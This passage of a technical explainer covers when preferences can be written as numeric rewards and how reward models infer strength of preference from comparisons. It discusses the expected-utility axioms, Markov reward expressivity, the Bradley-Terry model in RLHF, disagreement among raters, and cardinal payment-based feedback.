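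Jansen and colleagues let people also say which differences are larger, without giving exact sizes, and this is sometimes enough to settle a choice. Suppose the owner says that the step from lost to late matters more than the step from late to early. This puts $b$ above 0.5, which would settle the choice in favour of the main road if the shortcut delivered early only half the time. Because the shortcut delivers early 70% of the time, the ranking and this statement don't settle the choice.

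If the designer can't ask the owner, they can adopt a rule that always picks a policy, such as comparing the policies' median episodes or their chances of producing the better episode. The route then depends partly on the designer's attitude to risk, which the owner may not share.

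## When preferences can be written as a numeric reward

A designer who writes down a reward function assumes that the expert's preferences fit it. This means assuming that every episode has a utility, that the expert ranks lotteries over episodes by their average utility, and that each episode's utility is the sum of the rewards for its steps. Preferences can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

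Utilities for episodes are the easiest to obtain, because when there are finitely many episodes, it is enough to number them by rank. With infinitely many, utilities that match the ranking may not exist. Suppose the risk and duration of a journey can each take any value on a continuous scale, and an owner always prefers lower risk and uses duration only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that no single number per outcome can reproduce such a ranking.

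### Utilities that can be averaged

Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the conditions under which averages of utilities rank lotteries correctly. Write $L \succsim M$ when lottery $L$ is at least as good as lottery $M$, and $pL + (1-p)N$ for the lottery that leads to $L$ with probability $p$ and otherwise to $N$. The conditions, known as axioms, are:

- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$. The person can always name the better one or call them equally good.
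- **Transitivity.** If $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- **Independence.** For any lottery $N$ and any $p$ above 0, $L \succsim M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$. Mixing the same alternative into both options doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity.** If $L \succsim M \succsim N$, there is some $p$ for which $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$. A mixture of the best and the worst can always match the one in between.

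Completeness and transitivity together amount to a strict weak ordering of lotteries, which is how *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) states the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore require the same kind of ranking as Gilbert and colleagues, but over lotteries instead of episodes, and they also require independence and continuity.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility $u$ for episodes such that

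$$L \succsim M \iff \sum_h L(h)\,u(h) \ge \sum_h M(h)\,u(h).$$

Here $L(h)$ is the probability of episode $h$ under $L$. The utility is unique except for its unit and zero point, so it is cardinal.

The parcel example shows how the proof works. We assign utility 1 to an early parcel and 0 to a lost one. Continuity implies that some gamble between an early parcel and a lost one is as good as a late parcel. For the passport's owner, this gamble has a 95% chance of early delivery. Independence lets the owner replace a late parcel with this gamble in any lottery. The guarded shortcut delivers early with probability 0.7 and late with probability 0.3, so it is as good as a gamble that delivers early with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.985 and loses the parcel otherwise. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the probability of the best outcome is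 the lottery's expected utility.

A single utility or reward has no meaning by itself, because the unit and the zero point can be chosen freely. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a number such as a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it represents.

### Objections to the axioms

Some critics of completeness argue that certain things can't be measured on one scale. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, give the examples of happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the strength of this objection depends on what "preference" means. If it means what someone would choose, completeness holds automatically, because they have to choose something. If it means a considered judgement about which option is better, completeness can fail,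 because someone may have no such judgement. For example, a robot's owner may have no view about which of two routes is better, even though the robot has to take one.

Transitivity faces the problem of circular preferences, such as those of some of May's students.

Independence is more controversial. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends it by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin that decides whether a person gets $N$ or their choice of $L$ or $M$, but has hidden the result. If the coin selected $N$, the choice between $L$ and $M$ makes no difference. If it didn't, the person should choose whichever of the two they prefer.

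Many people make choices that violate independence. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed late parcel to a 70% chance of an early one, but switch when both chances are halved. Halving the chances means mixing each option with an equal chance of a lost parcel, so independence requires the preference to stay the same. This tendency to favour certainty is a form of the Allais paradox. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan conclude that independence excludes risk-sensitive goals, but it excludes only some of them. The passport's owner, for example, refuses a 30% risk of loss and still satisfies all four axioms.

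A limit on risk creates a clearer conflict. Suppose an owner wants the highest chance of an early delivery, provided that the chance of loss is at most 10%. The owner then prefers the main road to the unguarded shortcut. Now suppose that, whichever route the owner chooses, there is a two-thirds chance that the parcel will instead be delivered late for certain. Choosing the main road still guarantees a late delivery. Choosing the shortcut now gives a 10% chance of loss and about a 23% chance of early delivery, so the owner now prefers it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to show that goals with such limits can violate both independence and continuity.

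They also reply to the evidence about human choices by distinguishing people's goals from their behaviour. Someone can have goals that satisfy the axioms and still choose badly. This distinction explains mistakes, but not why an owner keeps the 10% limit after thinking the matter over.

Continuity fails for anyone who considers an outcome so bad that no chance of it is acceptable. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman call this condition "Safety First". Suppose a passport's owner feels this way about losing it. The owner prefers a certain early delivery to a late one, but prefers the late delivery to a gamble between early delivery and loss, however small the chance of loss. So no probability of loss makes the gamble exactly as good as the late delivery.

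The mathematician Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that the other three axioms still give utilities, but each utility may be a list of numbers. To compare two utilities, one compares their first numbers and uses later ones only to break ties. Under Safety First, two numbers are enough: the chance of avoiding the unacceptable outcome, and then the expected utility of the rest.

This rule is extreme when every option carries some risk. If one passport in a million is lost on the main road and slightly fewer on a detour, the owner has to accept the detour, however long it takes. Shakerinava and colleagues agree that such goals suit only cases where no trade-off is acceptable. They add that ordinary rewards may still be enough for a particular task if the environment is known and fixed. For example, when there are only a few policies to choose from, a large enough penalty can rule out every risky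 one.

### A utility that no sum of rewards fits

Suppose a robot lays a table with two plates, each of which can be blue (action $x$) or white (action $y$). The host likes the two matching tables, $xx$ and $yy$, equally and prefers them to the mixed ones, $xy$ and $yx$. After the first plate, the state records only that one plate is on the table. The host's preferences satisfy all four axioms if the host ranks lotteries by their probability of producing a matching table.

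Let $r_1$ be the reward for the first plate and $r_2$ the reward for the second. The returns then satisfy

$$G(xx) + G(yy) = r_1(x) + r_2(x) + r_1(y) + r_2(y) = G(xy) + G(yx).$$

If both matching tables had higher returns than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, so no rewards can reproduce the ranking. Discounting the second plate doesn't help, because it scales $r_2(x)$ and $r_2(y)$ equally.

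The robot can still produce a best episode by always choosing blue. A reward of 1 for each blue plate and 0 for each white one makes this policy optimal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that any policy that chooses one action per state can be made optimal with a reward of 1 for following it and −1 for deviating. But the reward for blue plates wrongly ranks a mixed table, with a return of 1, above two white plates, with a return of 0.

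That error matters if a guest lays the first plate and picks its colour at random. The robot should then match the guest's plate, but a robot rewarded for blue plates always adds a blue one, so half the tables have plates of different colours.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved that some rankings of episodes cannot be expressed as a Markovian reward. They also gave a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

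### Adding memory to the state

Including the first plate's colour in the state solves the plate problem. The robot can then receive a reward of 1 for a second plate that matches and 0 for everything else, so both matching tables have a return of 1 and both mixed tables have a return of 0.

The same approach works for any utility. Write $h \cdot t$ for a run $h$ followed by one more step $t$. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for that step as the change in utility:

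$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

Over an episode, these rewards add up to the utility of the complete episode minus that of the empty run, because the intermediate utilities cancel. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to split a reward for a whole sequence into rewards for its steps. The state has to distinguish all possible beginnings of a sequence.

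This can require a huge number of states. With 20 plates, there are more than a million different beginnings. But if the host only wants all the plates to match, the state needs to record just one of four values: no plates yet, all blue, all white, or mixed. The reward is −1 for the step that first spoils the match and 0 otherwise. Someone still has to identify what the state should record, as with the two prompts in the hand-washing system.

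Preferences that violate independence still violate it when the agent can remember past rewards. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses another 0 or 1. Suppose its designer values the average total minus three times the variance. The best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, which makes the total always 1 and the score 1. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75.

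Bowling and colleagues suggest solving this by adding information to the state. If the state includes the first number, some reward makes this policy optimal, but there is still no reward that reproduces all the designer's preferences. The designer prefers a certain total of 1 to a certain total of 0, yet an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0.

### Conditions for a sum

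Sometimes a sum of rewards fits the ranking of episodes but not the preferences over lotteries. Suppose a robot chooses twice whether to fetch a shoe or stay where it is. To its owner, a pair has utility 1, a single shoe 0.2 and no shoes 0. A reward of 0.5 per shoe ranks the episodes correctly, but it also makes one shoe as good as an even chance of a pair or nothing. The owner prefers the gamble, because its expected utility is 0.5 and a single shoe's utility is 0.2.

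Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh examined which extra conditions give step rewards. One is memorylessness: once the agent has reached a state, preferences about what happens next don't depend on how it got there. If $\tau$ is any run that ends in the state where lotteries $L$ and $M$ begin, then

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \iff L \succsim M.$$

The host violates this condition because the host wants the next plate to match the color of the last one, even though the state is the same whether that plate was blue or white. The shoes' owner satisfies the condition because fetching the next shoe is always better than staying.

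Memorylessness does not guarantee a plain sum. Together with the four axioms, it gives each step $t$ a reward $r(t)$ and a positive multiplier $m(t)$ for everything that follows:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(h).$$

In the shoe example, fetching has a reward of 0.2 and a multiplier of 4, and staying has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. A pair is worth 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1, and a single shoe is worth 0.2 whether the robot fetches it first or second.

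For a plain sum, all the multipliers have to be 1. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call the condition that ensures this additivity. Bowling and colleagues express it as a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose a coin decides between two futures, $A$ and $B$, and one of them has to begin with an extra step $t$. Someone whose utilities are plain sums doesn't mind which:

$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot A) + \tfrac12 B \;\sim\; \tfrac12 (t \cdot B) + \tfrac12 A.$$

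Let $t$ and $A$ both be "fetch a shoe" and let $B$ be "stay". The left side gives an even chance of two shoes or none, and the right side gives one shoe for certain. The owner isn't indifferent between them, so no plain sum of rewards can match the owner's preferences unless the state also records how many shoes the robot has. The robot could then receive 0.2 for the first shoe and 0.8 for the second.

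The general condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, allows discounting by changing the odds:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)} (t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)} (t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)} A.$$

They proved that a Markovian reward and discount factors between 0 and 1 can represent preferences exactly when the preferences satisfy this condition and the four axioms. The preferences, not the designer, determine the discount factor, which can differ from step to step. The shoes' owner would need a factor of 4, which is above the limit of 1. On this interpretation, Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis therefore holds only for goals that satisfy all five conditions.

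| Conditions | Utility of an episode |
|---|---|
| The four axioms | One number for each episode |
| The axioms and memorylessness | Step rewards with positive multipliers |
| The axioms and temporal $\gamma$-indifference | Step rewards with discount factors from 0 to 1 |
| The axioms and additivity | A plain sum of step rewards |
| The axioms and path-obliviousness | Value of the final state minus value of the first |

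Path-obliviousness, in the last row, applies when only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess as an example and contrast it with figure skating, where the whole performance counts. The robot carrying the vase is another example if the state includes the vase's condition. The reward for each step is then the change in the vase's value, so the robot gets a large penalty for dropping an intact vase and none for dropping a broken one.

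When preferences meet the conditions, finding the reward takes far fewer comparisons than ranking all the episodes. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that needs only the utilities of each step taken once and taken twice in a row. The reward is $r(t) = u(t)$, and for any step whose utility isn't zero, the discount factor is

$$\gamma(t) = \frac{u(t \cdot t)}{u(t)} - 1.$$

With 900 kinds of step, the algorithm has to place 1,801 short runs, including the empty run, on one scale by asking about gambles. It assumes the conditions hold without testing them in general, so it could miss preferences that depend on longer patterns.

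### Approximating a ranking

If no reward fits exactly, one can look for the closest. Drago and colleagues choose a utility $u$ and a Markovian reward $r$ together, so that the return $G_r(h)$ of every episode is as near as possible to its utility:

$$\eta^* = \min_{u,\,r} \sum_h \bigl(u(h) - G_r(h)\bigr)^2.$$

The utilities must preserve the ranking, with 1 for the best episode, 0 for the worst, and at least a fixed gap between neighbouring ranks. If $\eta^*$ is zero, the reward reproduces the chosen utilities exactly.

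Drago and colleagues proved that an agent maximizing this reward loses at most $2\sqrt{\eta^*}$ of expected utility compared with the best policy for $u$. The error on any episode is at most $\sqrt{\eta^*}$, so each policy's expected return is within $\sqrt{\eta^*}$ of its expected utility. In the worst case, the expected return is too high by $\sqrt{\eta^*}$ for the agent's policy and too low by the same amount for the best policy, which gives the factor of 2.

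For the plates, the closest reward gives every table a return of 0.5. Each of the four errors is 0.5, so $\eta^*$ is 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the bound is 2. That bound guarantees nothing, because utilities between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. This reward doesn't favor matching plates, so the robot may lose the full 1.

Many rewards fit the plates equally well. For example, raising both rewards for the first plate by 1 and lowering both for the second by 1 leaves every return the same. The matrix that Drago and colleagues invert to calculate the reward therefore has no inverse here. A pseudo-inverse avoids this problem by picking one of the equally good solutions.

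A perfect fit can also be misleading. For the shoes, the method can give a single shoe utility 0.5, which agrees with the ranking and makes $\eta^*$ zero. Suppose the robot can either bring one shoe for certain or take a 40% chance of bringing a pair and otherwise bring nothing. One shoe has the higher expected utility under the fitted reward (0.5 against 0.4), but the gamble does under the owner's utilities (0.4 against 0.2). The bound limits the loss only in the utilities that the method chose because they were easy to write as a sum.

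The method also needs a variable for every episode, so it is practical only for small problems or after someone has sorted the episodes into a manageable number of groups.

### Good behaviour without a reward

Colaço Carr and colleagues asked whether an agent needs a reward at all. Their model, the Direct Preference Process, consists of an environment, a fixed number of steps and a preference relation over lotteries of episodes. The environment's behavior may depend on the whole history. They call a policy optimal if it is best from the start and after every history that could occur under some policy.

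A complete and transitive ranking of lotteries isn't enough to guarantee such a policy. In a version of their counterexample, an agent has two opportunities to press a button. A lamp is off at the start, and after each opportunity it is on or off with equal probability, whatever the agent does. If every episode in a lottery begins with no press and the lamp off, more presses are better on average. For all other lotteries, fewer presses are better.

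At the start, the agent can't guarantee that the lamp will be off after its first action, so its best plan is never to press. But if it doesn't press and the lamp is off, only episodes with that beginning remain possible. Pressing then becomes better, so no policy is best at both points.

Colaço Carr and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition called consistency. If $M$ is at least as good as $L$, then $pM + (1-p)N$ must be at least as good as $pL + (1-p)N$. This is one direction of independence. Mixing the same alternative into both options may turn a preference into a tie but must not reverse it. The lamp example violates consistency because pressing is better once the lamp is off, but worse when the cases in which it is on are also counted.

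If the ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and consistent, there is provably always an optimal policy that never chooses at random. The agent can find it by working backwards. For every possible history with one action left, it selects the action that leads to the best lottery. It then does the same with two actions left, and so on back to the first action. Consistency ensures that a better choice later never makes the whole policy worse.

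Some preferences meet these conditions although no reward expresses them. Let $E$ be a set of unacceptable episodes, and let $L(E)$ be the chance that lottery $L$ produces one. Colaço Carr and colleagues score lotteries by

$$\varphi(L) = \begin{cases} \sum_h L(h)\,u(h) & \text{if } L(E) = 0, \\ \beta\, e^{L(E)} & \text{if } L(E) > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ is negative and lower than every utility. Lotteries without unacceptable episodes are compared by expected utility. All others rank below them, and only the chance of an unacceptable episode counts.

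Suppose losing the parcel is unacceptable. A certain early delivery is better than a certain late one, but the two options tie if each carries a 10% chance of loss, which violates independence. Continuity also fails, because no gamble between an early delivery and a lost parcel is as good as a late delivery. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, no reward can express these preferences, even one that depends on everything that has happened. It is still clear from the preferences that the robot should take the main road instead of the unguarded shortcut.

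Without consistency, every optimal policy may have to choose at random. This happens for the owner with the 10% limit when the only routes are the main road and the unguarded shortcut, because the robot then does best by taking the shortcut one time in three.

An optimal policy may also need to remember the past. Colaço Carr and colleagues proved that a limited memory is enough exactly when, for each group of equally long histories that the agent can't tell apart, one action is optimal after all of them. A robot that remembers only that one plate is on the table doesn't meet this condition, because the next plate must match the first. Always choosing blue produces a matching table, but isn't optimal in their sense, because it would be wrong after a white plate.

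Good behaviour can therefore be well defined without a reward, provided that the agent can compare the lotteries its actions lead to and that improving a later choice never makes an earlier plan worse. Preferences based on expected reward meet both requirements, but so do some other preferences. A ranking of episodes alone isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain, because it leaves many lotteries uncompared.

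## Inferring strength of preference from comparisons

Most systems that learn from comparisons choose between lotteries, although the people who train them only say which of two results is better. The systems infer numerical utilities from how consistent people's answers are. An episode that people choose over another nine times out of ten gets a much higher utility than the other, while one they choose six times out of ten gets a slightly higher utility.

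### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual formula in 1952. Every episode has a utility, and the probability that a person chooses $h$ over $h'$ is

$$\Pr(h \succ h') = \frac{e^{u(h)}}{e^{u(h)} + e^{u(h')}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(h) - u(h'))}}.$$

Episodes with equal utilities each win half the time. A gap of 1 gives the better episode a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. If people choose $h$ with probability $p$, one can solve for the gap:

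$$u(h) - u(h') = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Adding 5 to every utility doesn't change any of the probabilities, so the zero point is a convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes the utilities sum to zero.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this formula to train large neural networks. They compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning. While an agent acts in a game or a simulated robot's body, people compare pairs of one- or two-second clips of its behaviour, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their answers. The agent trains on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour provides new clips.

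The reward model gives every step a reward $\hat r$, and the utility of a clip is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the network to minimize the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(h,h',\mu)} \Bigl[\mu \ln \Pr(h \succ h') + (1-\mu) \ln \Pr(h' \succ h)\Bigr],$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose $h$, 0 if they chose $h'$, and 1/2 if they called the clips equally good. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that people could not compare. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the answers people gave. If people choose $h$ in 90% of many comparisons, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 90%, which means a gap of $\ln 9$, or 2.20.

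A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand, from about an hour of human answers. Developers of language models have since adopted the approach, asking people to compare two responses to the same prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry model "the standard probabilistic framework for pairwise preference learning". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model this way amounts to applying logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no answers, to differences in reward.

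### The parcel again

Suppose the owners of the cake and the passport each answer the same questions many times and sometimes contradict themselves.

| | Cake | Passport |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses early over late | 90% | 60% |
| Chooses late over lost | 60% | 90% |
| Utility gap, early minus late | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Utility gap, late minus lost | 0.41 | 2.20 |
| Utility of late, if lost is 0 and early is 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
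| Better route | Shortcut | Main road |

For the cake, the utility of a late parcel is 0.41/(2.20 + 0.41), or about 0.16. This is below the threshold of 0.7, so the robot should take the shortcut. For the passport, the two gaps are swapped, so the utility is 0.84 and the main road is better, even though the majority answers are the same for both owners.

The model also predicts the remaining comparison, between an early parcel and a lost one. The odds multiply, so either owner should choose the early parcel with odds of 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. An owner who always chooses the early parcel doesn't fit the model.

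Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they sometimes slip however large the difference is. Under this assumption, people choose the better option at most 95% of the time on average, and an observed rate of 90% implies a gap of 2.83 instead of 2.20. The utility of a late cake falls from 0.16 to 0.14.

The program learns less about strength of preference from owners who never err. If early always beats late, the loss from that question is 0.31 at a gap of 1 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, and keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. The same happens with late and lost. A gap of 90 between early and late and 10 between late and lost fits the answers almost perfectly, and so does the reverse, but the first puts the utility of a late parcel at 0.1 and the second at 0.9.

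A program can still return a definite number in this case if its designer added a penalty for large utilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses a common version that penalizes the sum of the squared utilities. If the owner compares all three pairs equally often and never errs, this penalty puts a late parcel exactly halfway between lost and early. The robot would then take the shortcut with the passport because of a term the designer added to make the calculation work.

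Real data sets rarely show how often people would choose each option because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, most data sets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. A reward model therefore has to treat similar pairs as repetitions of one question. For example, it might learn from deliveries to a thousand addresses that people choose early delivery over late delivery 90% of the time. But unless it knew what was in the parcels, it would group cake deliveries with passport deliveries.

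### What comparisons can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of a reward function one could recover from unlimited answers about a person's preferences. It assumes those preferences come from a sum of step rewards. The table lists three kinds of answers about complete episodes, from least to most informative.

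| Answers | What they leave undetermined |
|---|---|
| Error-free ranking of episodes | Potential shaping, overall scale, rewards for unreachable steps, and often the relative sizes of the differences |
| Preferences over lotteries | Potential shaping, overall scale, rewards for unreachable steps |
| Bradley–Terry choices with a known noise level | Potential shaping, rewards for unreachable steps |

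Potential shaping gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

For example, a robot might receive an extra reward of 2 for entering a park and lose 2 on leaving it. Without discounting, every journey that starts and ends outside the park keeps the same return. More generally, if $\Phi$ is the same in all starting states and zero in all final ones, every return shifts by the same amount, so the change cannot be detected by comparing complete episodes. The change is harmless because the best policies also stay the same.

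Comparisons don't determine the rewards for steps that were unreachable when people made them. For example, if a bridge is closed while people compare journeys, a robot that uses the learned reward after the bridge opens may behave badly there.

It may seem odd that noisy choices are more informative than error-free ones. With unlimited data, each pair comes up many times, and the frequencies give the exact size of every gap. To recover the overall scale as well, one has to know the noise level, which is the number $\beta$ in

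$$\Pr(h \succ h') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(h) - G(h'))}}.$$

Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as doubling all the rewards, so if $\beta$ is unknown, the scale of the rewards can't be determined. Scale doesn't affect which policy is best, so noisy choices and preferences over lotteries are each enough to find an optimal policy in a fixed environment. Skalse and colleagues note that error-free comparisons are not enough when outcomes are uncertain.

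Comparing fragments of episodes, as Christiano and colleagues did, can reveal more than comparing whole episodes. If people's choices between all possible fragments follow the Bradley–Terry model, they determine the reward for every possible step. This requires asking some unusual questions, such as whether a single step is better than no step. If people instead answer without error, their choices don't determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they determine only the order of the step rewards and which of them are positive, negative or zero.

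### Whether errors measure strength

Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy choices relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. People err more often when two episodes are hard to tell apart, but a difference that is hard to see can still matter. A customer offered delivery at 10:00 or 10:05 might always choose 10:00 while hardly caring about the five minutes. The same customer might choose at random between photographs of two vases, one of which will leak from a crack too fine to see. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these choices would give an enormous gap between the deliveries and none between the vases.

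Whitfill and Slocum make this argument with two pairs of responses from a language model. The worse response has an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. If people choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, the model learns to weight the two improvements equally.

The calculation also depends on the noise being equally strong for every question. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one in which each response has a range of possible scores, which requires fixing the scale of the noise. Suppose a confusing description of the lost parcel makes the cake owner's answers comparing late and lost parcels five times as noisy as the others. A 60% share then represents a gap of 2.03 instead of 0.41, and the utility of a late parcel is 0.48 instead of 0.16. The shape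 of the noise matters much less here, since the utility would be 0.17 with bell-shaped noise of equal strength for every question.

### Disagreement between people

When many people answer, a 60% share can also mean that 60% of them firmly prefer one option and 40% firmly prefer the other. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) treats answers as random because an expert can make mistakes, but this explanation works less well for a crowd.

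*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of language model responses. People disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other, not counting cases where everyone saw at most a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and found that more than 75% involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Errors in the responses, which some people may have missed, contributed to 14% of the disagreements sampled from one set and 24% of those from the other.

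Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry reward models predicted about as strong a preference when people disagreed as when they agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual answer instead of the majority's choice.

Pooling answers can also favour the wrong option. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot. Most of its student users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but for a minority this information is vital. Suppose 80% of users prefer other content by 1 unit of utility and 20% prefer the grant information by 10. On average, the grant information is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. If nobody makes mistakes, 80% of the answers favour the other content, and the fitted model scores it higher by $\ln 4$, or 1.39.

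Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there are more than two options, a model fitted to pooled answers ranks them by their average chance of beating another option. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. As in other elections, the people answering can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Noise within each person's answers doesn't remove the problem. If each student follows the Bradley–Terry model, those who slightly prefer the other content choose it 73% of the time, and those who need the grant information almost never do. The other content still wins about 58% of the comparisons overall.

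*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) proves that no method can always find the option with the highest average utility if each person makes only one comparison. Each person's utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If people choose an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, then for any method there are populations in which the best option has about 2.5 times the average utility of the option the method selects. Repeating comparisons many times with one person would reveal that person's utilities, but few people would answer the same question a hundred times, and those who remembered their earlier answers would not answer independently.

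### Asking for the strength directly

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers should collect cardinal feedback. The proof of their theorem resembles the case of the cake and the passport. It considers two developers who agree on the better response to each prompt but prefer different models because they weigh the prompts differently.

The theorem assumes error-free answers, so it doesn't rule out learning strength of preference from how often people choose each response. The argument against that relies on the spelling example, the lack of repeated comparisons, and a new data set. For the data set, five people gave more than 25,000 answers about how much they would pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one. One person gave a high value, 6.34 after rescaling, to replacing an error message with a proper explanation of data structures. Replacing a description of the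 nuclear family with a slightly more formal one was worth only 0.13.

If $w$ is the stated payment for replacing response $y$ with $y'$, their method chooses rewards that minimize

$$\sum \bigl(r(y') - r(y) - w\bigr)^2.$$

An owner who would pay $1 to turn a lost parcel into a late one and $9 to turn a late parcel into an early one would give a late parcel a utility of 0.1.

Whitfill and Slocum compared training on payments with direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to a language model without training a separate reward model. In their simplest experiment, people compared two language models that differed on three prompts, judging them on each prompt and overall. Training on payments favoured the model that the person preferred overall in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training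 on payments led to an acceptable choice 92% of the time and training on comparisons 33%, with either choice counted as acceptable when the person had no preference.

In a simulation, an existing reward model supplied exact values. Training on the sizes of the differences between these values gave a 50% higher average reward than training on only their signs, and it did better after 2,000 steps than training on signs did after 14,000. The simulation shows how useful strength of preference can be when it is reported without error.

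The gains were smaller when they trained a chatbot on the payments that people had actually stated:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, for differences in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

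Training on payments made the chatbot succeed more often on the differences that people would pay more for, and less often on style. Most of the percentages are close to chance, so this experiment is better evidence for the idea of setting priorities than for the method as a way to train a good chatbot.

Whitfill and Slocum offer two further, weaker pieces of evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. A system trained on payments predicted new payments with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons, but the second system had no payment data to learn from. They also found that the payments did not follow the logistic distribution, which they say the model requires. But the model's assumption is about repeated answers to the same question, and it allows the size of the gap between options to vary in any way from question to question.

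### Objections to cardinal feedback

People use numerical scores differently from one another, as specialists did when they scored Chinese paintings. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) finds that comparisons can give more accurate estimates than scores if the comparisons have low enough noise, even though each one carries less information. Wirth and colleagues also doubt that experts can reliably convey the extra information in numbers.

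Whitfill and Slocum reply that money is a familiar scale on which $5 is worth five times as much as $1. They ask people how much the difference between two responses is worth, so people still make a comparison. To correct for people who name higher sums in general, they divide each person's answers by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. Even so, their five raters agreed only about 67% of the time on a small test set.

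Comparing strengths between people is harder. A student from a poor family may need the grant information badly and still offer less for it than a rich student would pay for a better-written essay tip. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of wealth, but also any real difference in how much the two students care. Whitfill and Slocum avoid this problem by aiming to serve only the developer's preferences and treating the raters as a source of information about those preferences. This approach suits a parcel with one owner better than a chatbot with millions of users.

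The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that hypothetical answers do not differ greatly from those of people who really pay. But raters who pay nothing can exaggerate without losing money, and they have more room to do so when giving a number than when choosing between two responses.

An agent acting under uncertainty needs von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, but stated payments measure what an improvement is worth when it is certain. The two match only if the person is also risk-neutral about money. Someone who would pay $2 to have a late passport arrive early and $8 to have a lost one arrive late gives "late" a utility of 0.8, on a scale from 0 for "lost" to 1 for "early", but might refuse gambles that would be worth taking at that utility. Whitfill and Slocum mention choices between lotteries as another way to collect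 cardinal feedback, and a standard gamble would measure the utility the agent needs.

The raters reported that naming a sum took only about 6–10% longer than choosing a response, so the extra time is less of an obstacle than one might expect.

### Weaker signs of strength

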